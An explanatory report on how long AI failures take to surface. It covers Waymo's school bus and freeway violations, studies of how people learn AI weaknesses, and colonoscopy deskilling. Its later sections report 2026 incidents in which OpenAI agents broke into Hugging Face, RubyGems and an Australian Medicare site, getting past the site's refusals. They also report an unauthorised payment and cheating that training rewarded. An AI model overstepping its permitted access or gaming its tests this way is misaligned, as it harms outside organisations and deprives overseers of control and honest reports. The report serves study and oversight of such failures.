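Further violations followed, including one in Austin on 25 March described in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In November 2026, a year after the fix, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

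If Waymo's statement is accurate, it is good evidence of improvement. An opinion article in School Transportation News counted 25 violations in Austin over about seven months, or roughly 3.6 a month. Waymo's cars had since gone about five months without a citation, excluding the summer holidays. By the 3/*n* rule, a citation rate above 0.6 a month is therefore implausible. The true violation rate could be higher because citations can miss violations, particularly where buses have no cameras. Still, the repairs probably did work in Austin, some months after Waymo first said they had.

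NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that human drivers in Austin had received more than 6,700 citations for breaking the same law since August 2025, while Waymo had 19. But Waymo had only a little over 100 cars in the city. The opinion article calculated that one Waymo car in four had passed a bus illegally, compared with one in 263 other vehicles in greater Austin, and called Waymo 65 times worse.

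Counting by vehicle exaggerates the difference, because a taxi drives much farther than a private car. If a private car covers 1,000 miles a month, the article's figures work out to one violation per 1.8 million miles for human drivers. Waymo's 25 violations come to one per 840,000 miles, even counting every driverless mile it drove in Austin through June 2026. By this rough estimate, Waymo's cars passed buses illegally at least twice as often per mile as human drivers did. The estimate could overstate the difference, since many vehicles in greater Austin rarely meet one of the district's buses.

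No child was hurt in these roughly 30 violations, but that is too few to show that passing a bus was safe. By the same rule, the collision rate could have been as high as one in ten violations. The real risk was probably much lower, because the cars could still detect pedestrians and brake for them.

| Stage | School bus failures |
|---|---|
| Authority given | Public driverless service from October 2020 |
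| Failure first appeared | 22 September 2025 by Waymo's account, possibly earlier in Atlanta |
| Failure noticed | September 2025, by Waymo, bus cameras and a television station |
| Remedy | New software in November 2025, but violations continued until March 2026 |
| Responsibility | Waymo received the citations, federal inquiry into the recall opened in November 2026 |
| System replaced by then? | Yes, Waymo had updated its software again by June 2026 |

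Waymo put a fix on every car eight weeks after the first event it recognised, while Boeing needed two years for the 737 MAX. Outside institutions took much longer to find out whether Waymo's fix was good enough. Traffic fines did not help much either. Fines seem to work on people, since only 1% of ticketed drivers in Austin offend again, according to the opinion article. But a fine on Waymo does not affect its cars until engineers find the cause and change the software, although a successful change then reaches the whole fleet.

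### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo's repairs also failed to last on freeways. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into active construction lanes. Waymo paused freeway service again, began updating its software on 16 June and resumed service on 25 June. It also recalled 3,871 vehicles.

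On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, and that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after both an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

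The DMV acted within a week, without waiting for an injury or an explanation. Koopman, quoted in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), welcomed the ban as a firmer response than regulators had given before. The ban is consistent with Waymo's safety record, since the comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, where the cars can still operate. Austin's school district had asked for a similarly narrow restriction a year earlier but had no power to impose it.

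### Why a good average can hide a specific failure

An average gives little weight to rare situations. Imagine a driverless car with 5% of the human risk on almost every mile, but 100 times the human risk on one mile in 10,000. Its overall risk would be 6% of a human driver's, so an analyst would report a 94% reduction in risk instead of 95%. The problem would be hard to notice in the total, but it could be very serious for the few people on those miles.

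Crash totals leave out many failures. NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report crashes, so a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone isn't counted. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Austin had recorded 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including cars that ignored police directions or blocked traffic, though very few were collisions. When CBS News asked about the federal investigation, Waymo answered with its figures on injury crashes. Those figures are a good argument against taking all its cars off the road, but they don't measure whether the cars stop for school buses.

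Regulators also depend on companies for much of what they know. For example, NHTSA asked Waymo to list similar school bus incidents by a deadline in January 2026. An earlier case shows the danger of relying on companies for information. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The California DMV said Cruise at first showed it only the video up to the initial stop, which Cruise disputed. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the company later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

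Austin's school district did not have this problem because it had its own cameras. It could count Waymo's violations without asking the company, and when Waymo said in November 2025 that it had fixed its software, the district could check that claim against its videos.

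## Experiments on whether people learn how AI systems fail

Austin's school district could check Waymo's claims against its own videos. Most people who work with an AI system have no such record and rely on their sense of what the system does well, which psychologists call a mental model. Researchers can measure it by asking people to predict when a system will be right and checking their predictions against the results. If predictions became accurate after a little practice, the need to build a mental model would not delay adaptation for long.

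### Learning what an AI is good at

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, paid 203 American crowd workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI system. They earned a bonus for judging the partner accurately. The researchers had matched the AI partners' scores to the human partners' scores on each topic, so participants had no reason based on the scores to rate the AI higher.

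A third of the participants never saw real scores. On average they expected a human partner to beat them by 0.8 questions out of 12, and an AI partner by 3.0. The other participants saw the correct scores after every set, and adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions above an equally accurate person, and a weak AI about 0.2 above an equally weak person. Feedback therefore seems to have removed most of the bias in favour of AI, which was about 2.2 questions among participants who saw no real scores.

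Participants found it harder to learn which topics the AI was good at. Kelly and colleagues studied this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains a score by the difference between a person's ability and the difficulty of the questions. They applied it both to the scores partners got and to the scores participants expected them to get. One version gave each partner a single ability, and another gave each partner a separate ability for each topic. The version with separate abilities predicted participants' later estimates of the AI's scores slightly better. It typically assigned a probability of about 18% to the estimate a participant actually made, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for a random guess among the 13 possible scores.

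So people noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they expected its abilities to rise and fall together far more than they expected a person's to. After seeing a weak AI's first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been underestimating it. Even after four rounds, their estimates for each topic were too close to the AI's overall average. Someone who makes this mistake at work will rely on a system too much where it is weakest and too little where it is strongest.

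Participants also seemed to judge other people's ability by starting from their own and adjusting up or down, but they did this less with AI. That makes sense if AI fails as differently from people as Schneier and Sanders say, but it leaves users with little basis for judging an AI's ability.

Matching the AI partners to the human partners made the comparison fair, but it also made the test easier than real life. Both had roughly the same strong and weak topics, so the experiment did not include failures that no person would make. The AI systems dated from January 2023 or earlier. Newer models know far more trivia, so expecting them to score high on every topic would probably be less of a mistake today.

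### Judging a model from a single answer

People often decide what to use a model for after seeing much less than 16 rounds of scores. They ask it a few questions and guess how it would do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this guesswork the human generalisation function. In their online survey, respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

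For most pairs of questions chosen at random, respondents did not revise their estimates. When they did, they often had sensible reasons. For instance, a wrong answer about chemistry would make people doubt the model on metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy would not change their expectations of its arithmetic. Respondents also seemed more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer than after a right one.

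Sensible rules for predicting where an AI will succeed can still mislead people. Llama-2, a model Meta released in 2023, correctly tracked which positions footballers were playing after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical puzzle. Respondents who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle.

A more capable model can therefore be less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who tests the weaker model finds its limit and gives it only arithmetic, so it is always right. The same user sees the stronger model solve an advanced problem, assumes it can do everything easier, and gives it all three kinds of work. If the work is split evenly among the three kinds, a third of the answers are wrong.

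To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's beliefs against the answers of eight models. Write *b* for the believed chance that a model is right, *y* for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and *α* for how much a wrong answer matters relative to a right one. The score for one question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

High confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones both raise the score. The value of *α* also determines how sure someone should be before using a model. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses *α*, using the model is worthwhile when *b* > *α*(1 − *b*), or *b* > *α*/(1 + *α*). This threshold is 50% if right and wrong answers matter equally, and 99% if a wrong answer matters 99 times as much. The researchers averaged the scores and scaled them to run from 0 to 1.

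| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (small) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (largest version) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

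That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. GPT-4 trailed Alpaca by only 0.013 at the 99% threshold, and the scores are estimates from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The beliefs also came from a statistical model fitted to the survey, not from people who had watched GPT-4 work. And the scaling gives a language model almost no credit for making fewer mistakes, so GPT-4 could score slightly worse than Alpaca at the highest threshold and still do much less harm, because people would have fewer wrong answers to believe.

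A different result in the same table worries me less as a comparison between models and more as a general fact about users.

At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, and all eight models scored below 0.4. This means that wrong answers were estimated to have, in people's minds, a more than 60% chance of being right on average. After seeing one answer, people could hardly tell where a model would fail, whether the model was strong or weak.

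### Do surprising mistakes put people off?

People might still protect themselves if strange mistakes made them wary. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft Research with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a chain of three boxes to larger diagrams with branches. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex.

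Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents to participants who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen. Bids fell as they should have, but by only 6 cents when the value fell by 20. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could. Still, people who had seen a good tool seem to have relied on it too little, whereas Kelly and colleagues' participants expected too much of AI.

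Anthis and colleagues had predicted that failures on easy diagrams would put people off more than failures on hard ones. The average bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be chance. Failures on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI somewhat more, in line with two earlier studies. These failures may also have lowered bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but the researchers found this while exploring the data and would need to test it again.

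Their explanation is that people can accept an odd tool if its oddness is easy to learn. Nobody is confused, for example, that a calculator is far better than a person at arithmetic but useless at conversation. In the experiment, all the failures were at one end of the range of difficulty, so the pattern was fairly easy to see. The researchers expect that failures with no visible pattern would discourage people more, but they have not tested this. If they are right, users would find it hardest to learn the kind of failure Schneier and Sanders describe, which is spread almost at random across subjects.

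### An update can undo what users have learned

A user who has learned a system's weaknesses may have to start again when the developer replaces it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this with an online game. Crowd workers inspected 150 imaginary objects for defects with help from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the computer find the correct answer, but then they earned nothing.

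Always accepting Marvin's answer also earned nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 cents equals 0.2 × 16 cents. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong. Its mistakes followed a rule, such as failing on blue squares, which workers could discover by playing.

Halfway through the game, some workers got an updated Marvin that was right 85% of the time. If the update only removed mistakes, so that Marvin failed only on small blue squares, the workers earned more. If it introduced new mistakes, they earned less than workers who kept the old, less accurate Marvin.

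An update that makes Marvin fail less often can still sharply reduce a worker's earnings. Suppose Marvin fails on 20 of every 100 objects, all of them blue squares. A worker who knows this accepts the other 80 answers and earns $3.20. An update then reduces the failures to 15, none of them on blue squares. If the worker keeps to the old rule, 65 of the 80 accepted answers are right and 15 are wrong, so the worker earns only 20 cents. Workers in the game could recover by learning the new rule, but a doctor in the same position might harm patients before noticing the change.

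Bansal and colleagues also measured how often retraining breaks answers that used to be right. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 past cases and then on 5,000. The new models were always better overall, but they kept only 40–76% of the old models' correct answers. The lowest figure was for a model of hospital deaths whose chance of ranking two patients correctly had risen from 68% to 77%. A routine update would probably break fewer answers, because the old models here were poor and the new ones were trained on 25 times as many cases.

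Developers can reduce the problem. Training normally penalises a model for each error, and Bansal and colleagues added a further penalty for errors on cases the old model had got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + *λ* × penalty for new errors.

A larger *λ* keeps more of the old correct answers. In the tests, developers could keep noticeably more of them with little loss of accuracy, but keeping nearly all of them reduced accuracy much more. The method suits systems whose answers are clearly right or wrong. It would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because the developer cannot list everything that users have come to rely on. Still, developers have some control over the turnover in the toy model.

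### Doctors who get used to AI help

Knowing where a system fails is of limited use to someone who can no longer do the work without it. Air France 447's pilots had little practice at flying manually at high altitude, and doctors who perform colonoscopies may face a similar problem. They search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some hospitals use AI that draws a box around possible growths on the screen. Patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so the share of colonoscopies that find at least one is a standard measure of quality.

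In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the details. The study compared only colonoscopies performed without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before and 145 of 648 after, a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors were experienced; according to The Hospitalist, each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

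The study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to be examined before or after, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. If doctors kept the AI for those most likely to have growths, for example, the patients examined without it would have had fewer growths to find. The fall was also larger in centres that had started with high detection rates, as one would expect if some of those rates had been high by luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

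A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

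| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in these doctors' performance from before they had AI to afterwards, so using it had neither taught them much nor made them worse. AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors at any stage.

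The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may search less carefully while they are used to AI and recover when it is gone. An eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI, which might explain how this happens. Recovery would help little in a hospital that uses AI permanently, because the hospital would discover the loss only when the system broke down or missed something.

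The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out a serious loss. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last stage. All of the less experienced doctors had also gained over a year of ordinary practice since the start, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

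### What helps, and what years of practice might add

Feedback has the best evidence. In the trivia experiment, it corrected most of people's general overestimate of AI within a few rounds, but it did much less to teach them the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues suggest telling people about a system's particular weaknesses before they start. That seems sensible for a hospital tool that changes every few years, but Bansal and colleagues doubt it would work for frequently updated systems, because experts would have to keep retraining and developers often cannot summarise what has changed in a form people can use.

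A system can also display how confident it is in each answer, so that users would not have to remember its weak points. This works only if the confidence is accurate, meaning that answers marked 90% are right about nine times in ten. Bansal and colleagues point out that machine-learning models' confidence scores are often wrong. Developers have since tried highlighting the uncertain parts of a text or a piece of code, but Anthis and colleagues consider it unsettled what makes people trust generative AI appropriately. The evidence for keeping a system's behaviour stable is stronger, because workers in Marvin's game did better after an update that added no new mistakes, though the game had only one simple rule to learn.

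All the prediction experiments were short, and most participants had no special knowledge of the task. Kelly and colleagues' participants saw at most 192 questions, and the survey respondents saw a single answer before revising each estimate. A radiologist may see thousands of cases with the same tool, discuss its odd behavior with colleagues, and have a career at stake. These experiments may therefore underestimate what professionals can learn, since a radiologist could notice patterns that nobody would find in an hour.

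The experiments may also overestimate how well people learn how AI systems fail, because feedback in the laboratory is unusually good. The workers in the Marvin experiment learned immediately whether each answer was right. A doctor who misses a growth may not hear of it for years, if ever, and the nurses and doctors who used Epic's sepsis tool could not see most of its failures from the ward. Even long experience teaches people little about mistakes they never discover. Gaining experience also takes time, which rapid turnover may not allow.

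The Norwegian trial used one version of the software for more than three years, but it measured how many growths doctors found, not whether they could predict what the AI would miss. A hospital could test that ability directly. When Mass General Brigham ran Epic's new sepsis model without showing anyone the scores, it could also have asked its doctors which patients they expected the model to miss. Asking again each year and after every update would show whether the doctors' predictions were improving faster than the software was changing.

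## AI agents in 2026: how long their unauthorised actions took to find and report

In 2026, an AI system's failures sometimes took months to discover, even for the company that had built it. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. While the company was training and testing AI agents, some acted outside their permitted environment and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had not given the agents authority over those systems, but it had let them work through long tasks without anyone approving each step.

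Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI's cases are easier to date because victims, outside researchers, the Australian government and the company have all published records of them.

### Hugging Face: nine days to find the source

Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. At the time, it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face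 systems, companies say*.

OpenAI did not know either. According to its later technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. Staff looking into it the next day found Hugging Face credentials, contacted Hugging Face again, and realised that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July.

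Tracing the attack to its source took nine days from its start, which was fast compared with the earlier cases but depended partly on luck. The alert on 19 July was triggered by new activity that day, not by the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to trace the attack to them.

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period left out several earlier warnings.

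### Warnings before the attack

Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it was not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an internal service had failed, investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

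The June alert was hard to interpret because the test required agents to look for security weaknesses. Detecting hacking does not by itself show whether it is part of the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that, according to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company took the activity for part of the test.

Information also did not reach the people who needed it. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand that agents were communicating with each other or why it mattered, although another team had seen some of this communication in May. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Knight Capital had a similar problem when hardly anyone read the warnings its system emailed.

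The missed signs in May also had consequences for training. OpenAI trained the main model behind the July attack, an unreleased research model, during the period when agents could message each other and reach the internet. Its review of the training records found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the incident. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's explanation that when a scoring program does not detect cheating, it rewards it, and the model becomes more likely to cheat next time. An undetected fault in a model, unlike one in an aircraft sensor, can therefore grow stronger with further training.

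### RubyGems: four months without a culprit

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that began on 11 May on RubyGems, which distributes free software components written in the programming language Ruby. By the next day, a member of the RubyGems security team had announced a "major malicious attack" and paused new registrations, but it took four months for anyone to identify the attacker publicly.

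On 11 September, researchers at the non-profit Nightingale Collective reported that they believed OpenAI's agents were responsible. Their evidence was circumstantial but fairly strong. Hundreds of the uploaded packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the agents had also retrieved 49 of the same files as agents in a separate incident on a German wiki. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

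OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but described their tasks as benign and the information they retrieved as public. The researchers say the agents also tried to steal users' credentials. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempts succeeded, but said it could not determine whether AI agents had created or published the packages, according to The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*.

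The researchers believed OpenAI had never told RubyGems about the attack. Willison sees two possible explanations: OpenAI still could not find the attack in its logs after two months of investigating the Hugging Face breach, or it had found the attack and kept quiet. OpenAI's statement does not make clear whether the failure was in monitoring or disclosure.

In the wiki case, the problem was disclosure. A week before the RubyGems report, the same group had described roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company had considered it similar to other cases of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) that it had already described.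 Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which the company conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand".

### The Medicare portal: 83 days to an email

Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public information, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

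The delays after that are unusually clear, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in the Australian parliament on 23 November, after a senator had requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out in order:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent gains access | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
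| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency confirms the weakness and takes the site offline | 88 |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 88 days before the site went offline. It found the incident only by reviewing billions of past agent runs, then took another four weeks to tell Australia. The company attributed those weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It could have sent a warning before finishing its investigation. It also emailed the warning to a mailbox that the public uses to report security problems, and nobody at the agency noticed it for a day and a half.

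The website's defences did not reveal the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said they had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before it found a way around them, according to the Ukrainian-language site bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Apparently none of these refusals led anyone at Services Australia to investigate.

Once they had read the email, officials treated the incident as an ordinary security flaw. They rated its impact "low", and a briefing for the minister said it had no regulatory implications. Nobody told the AI Safety Institute, which Australia had launched earlier that year, until an adviser to the minister asked about it. The official in charge of security replied that verifying and fixing the problem had come first. That order is sensible for a weak website, but an AI institute might have asked sooner whether the same agent had tried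 other sites, which Australia later had to check. The official also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent, so the government, as well as the company, might have delayed the news.

### Who noticed first?

| | Hugging Face | RubyGems | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents acted | 11–13 July | From 11 May | 19 June |
| First to notice | Victim, within days | Victim, by the next day | OpenAI, by 12 August |
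| Who found the source | OpenAI and the victim, 20 July | Outside researchers, 11 September | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| Time until the victim knew the source | 9 days | About 4 months | 83 days |

The reader who told Karnofsky that people would notice an AI's thefts was largely right about Hugging Face and RubyGems. Both companies employ people to watch for attacks, and both raised the alarm quickly, but each could see only its own side of the attack. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, but mostly did not search them until after the Hugging Face breach. Outside researchers found the cases where agents had left public traces. Journalists published details that companies and governments had not, but do not appear to have been the first to notice any of these incidents.

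Discovery was slower when an agent disrupted nothing. By 16 October OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. Forlini reports that the company did not discover or disclose most of the incidents until months later. One agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it and used it to make a payment on 26 June, which OpenAI discovered in September. Another agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag this as a problem.

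Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to a brief mention by bzh.life. bzh.life does not report when the incident was discovered, or whether Google or one of the companies noticed it first.

These intervals cover only incidents that were eventually found, so they probably understate the typical delay. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times and had made only 27 of those cases public, according to Infobae. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KPBS carried, that the state's lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

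The known cases depend heavily on which companies publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took 24 incidents from developers' public documents, and 21 of them came from Anthropic, perhaps only because Anthropic looked harder or published more. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

### Comparing the delays with turnover

A three-month delay matters more if developers have replaced the system by the time anyone understands what it did. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the leading AI model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks.

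OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack well within the leading model's median tenure, and published its full explanation 46 days after the attack began, or about one median tenure. Australia heard about the Medicare portal after 83 days, or about 1.7 median tenures, and the RubyGems delay lasted about 2.5. The leading model had therefore typically changed once or twice by the time an outsider learned of an agent's misconduct.

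This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. A new leading model often comes from a rival company, and the model it overtakes may stay in use for months. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, and OpenAI stopped all use of it by 25 July. The unauthorised payment is a more direct example of a company replacing its own model. The agent that made the payment ran on a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, and by the time OpenAI disclosed the case in October, its flagship was GPT-6 Astra, from the next generation.

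Whether that lesson was still useful depends on how much the newer model behaves like the older one.

### Do newer agents fail less?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that developers have mostly measured the wrong thing, the share of tasks an agent completes. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also assess whether a system behaves the same way each time and how bad its failures are. The researchers, two of whom wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, turned these concerns into twelve measures and applied them to 15 models on two sets of tasks.

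| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed |
| Robustness | Does it cope when a tool fails or a user rewords the request? | Success rate under disturbance ÷ normal success rate, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
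| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | 1 − chance of a violation × average severity |

A success rate is not enough to judge an agent because it leaves out consistency. Suppose two agents each complete half their tasks. The first always succeeds at the same half and fails at the rest, so every *p* is 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The second has an even chance of succeeding at every task, so every *p* is 0.5 and its consistency is 0. A manager can give the first agent only the tasks it does well, but has to check everything the second one does. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten at every task has a consistency of only 0.64.

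Across 24 months of model releases, models became more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. The leading developers had similar results, which suggests the problem is not one company's mistake.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured consistency. An agent that used to fail a hard task every time and now succeeds half the time has become more capable, but its consistency on that task has fallen from 1 to 0. The lower score is still a fair warning to anyone who wants to rely on the agent, because it was easy to see that the old one could not do the task.

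The researchers report safety separately from the overall score because an average could hide rare catastrophes, much as Waymo's crash totals hid the school bus violations. A language model judges whether the agent broke a rule, which is a weakness of the safety measure. Such judgments call for caution because OpenAI's grader missed some of the problems with the hospital bed data. The study also excludes deliberate attacks on agents.

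If reliability changes slowly, many failure modes may carry over from one model to the next, so replacing a model after seven weeks may make less of what people learned about it obsolete than the short period suggests. OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face breach supports this. The agents were looking online for the answers to their test instead of solving it. The boat-racing program had the same general fault, and OpenAI had studied this kind of fault for about a decade. Even so, its on-call staff did not recognise it on 27 June.

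### What users expect of their agents

Most people who use agents have far less information than OpenAI's staff. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in early 2026 in which six agents were given email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and wide control over their own computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, and many tried to trick or break them.

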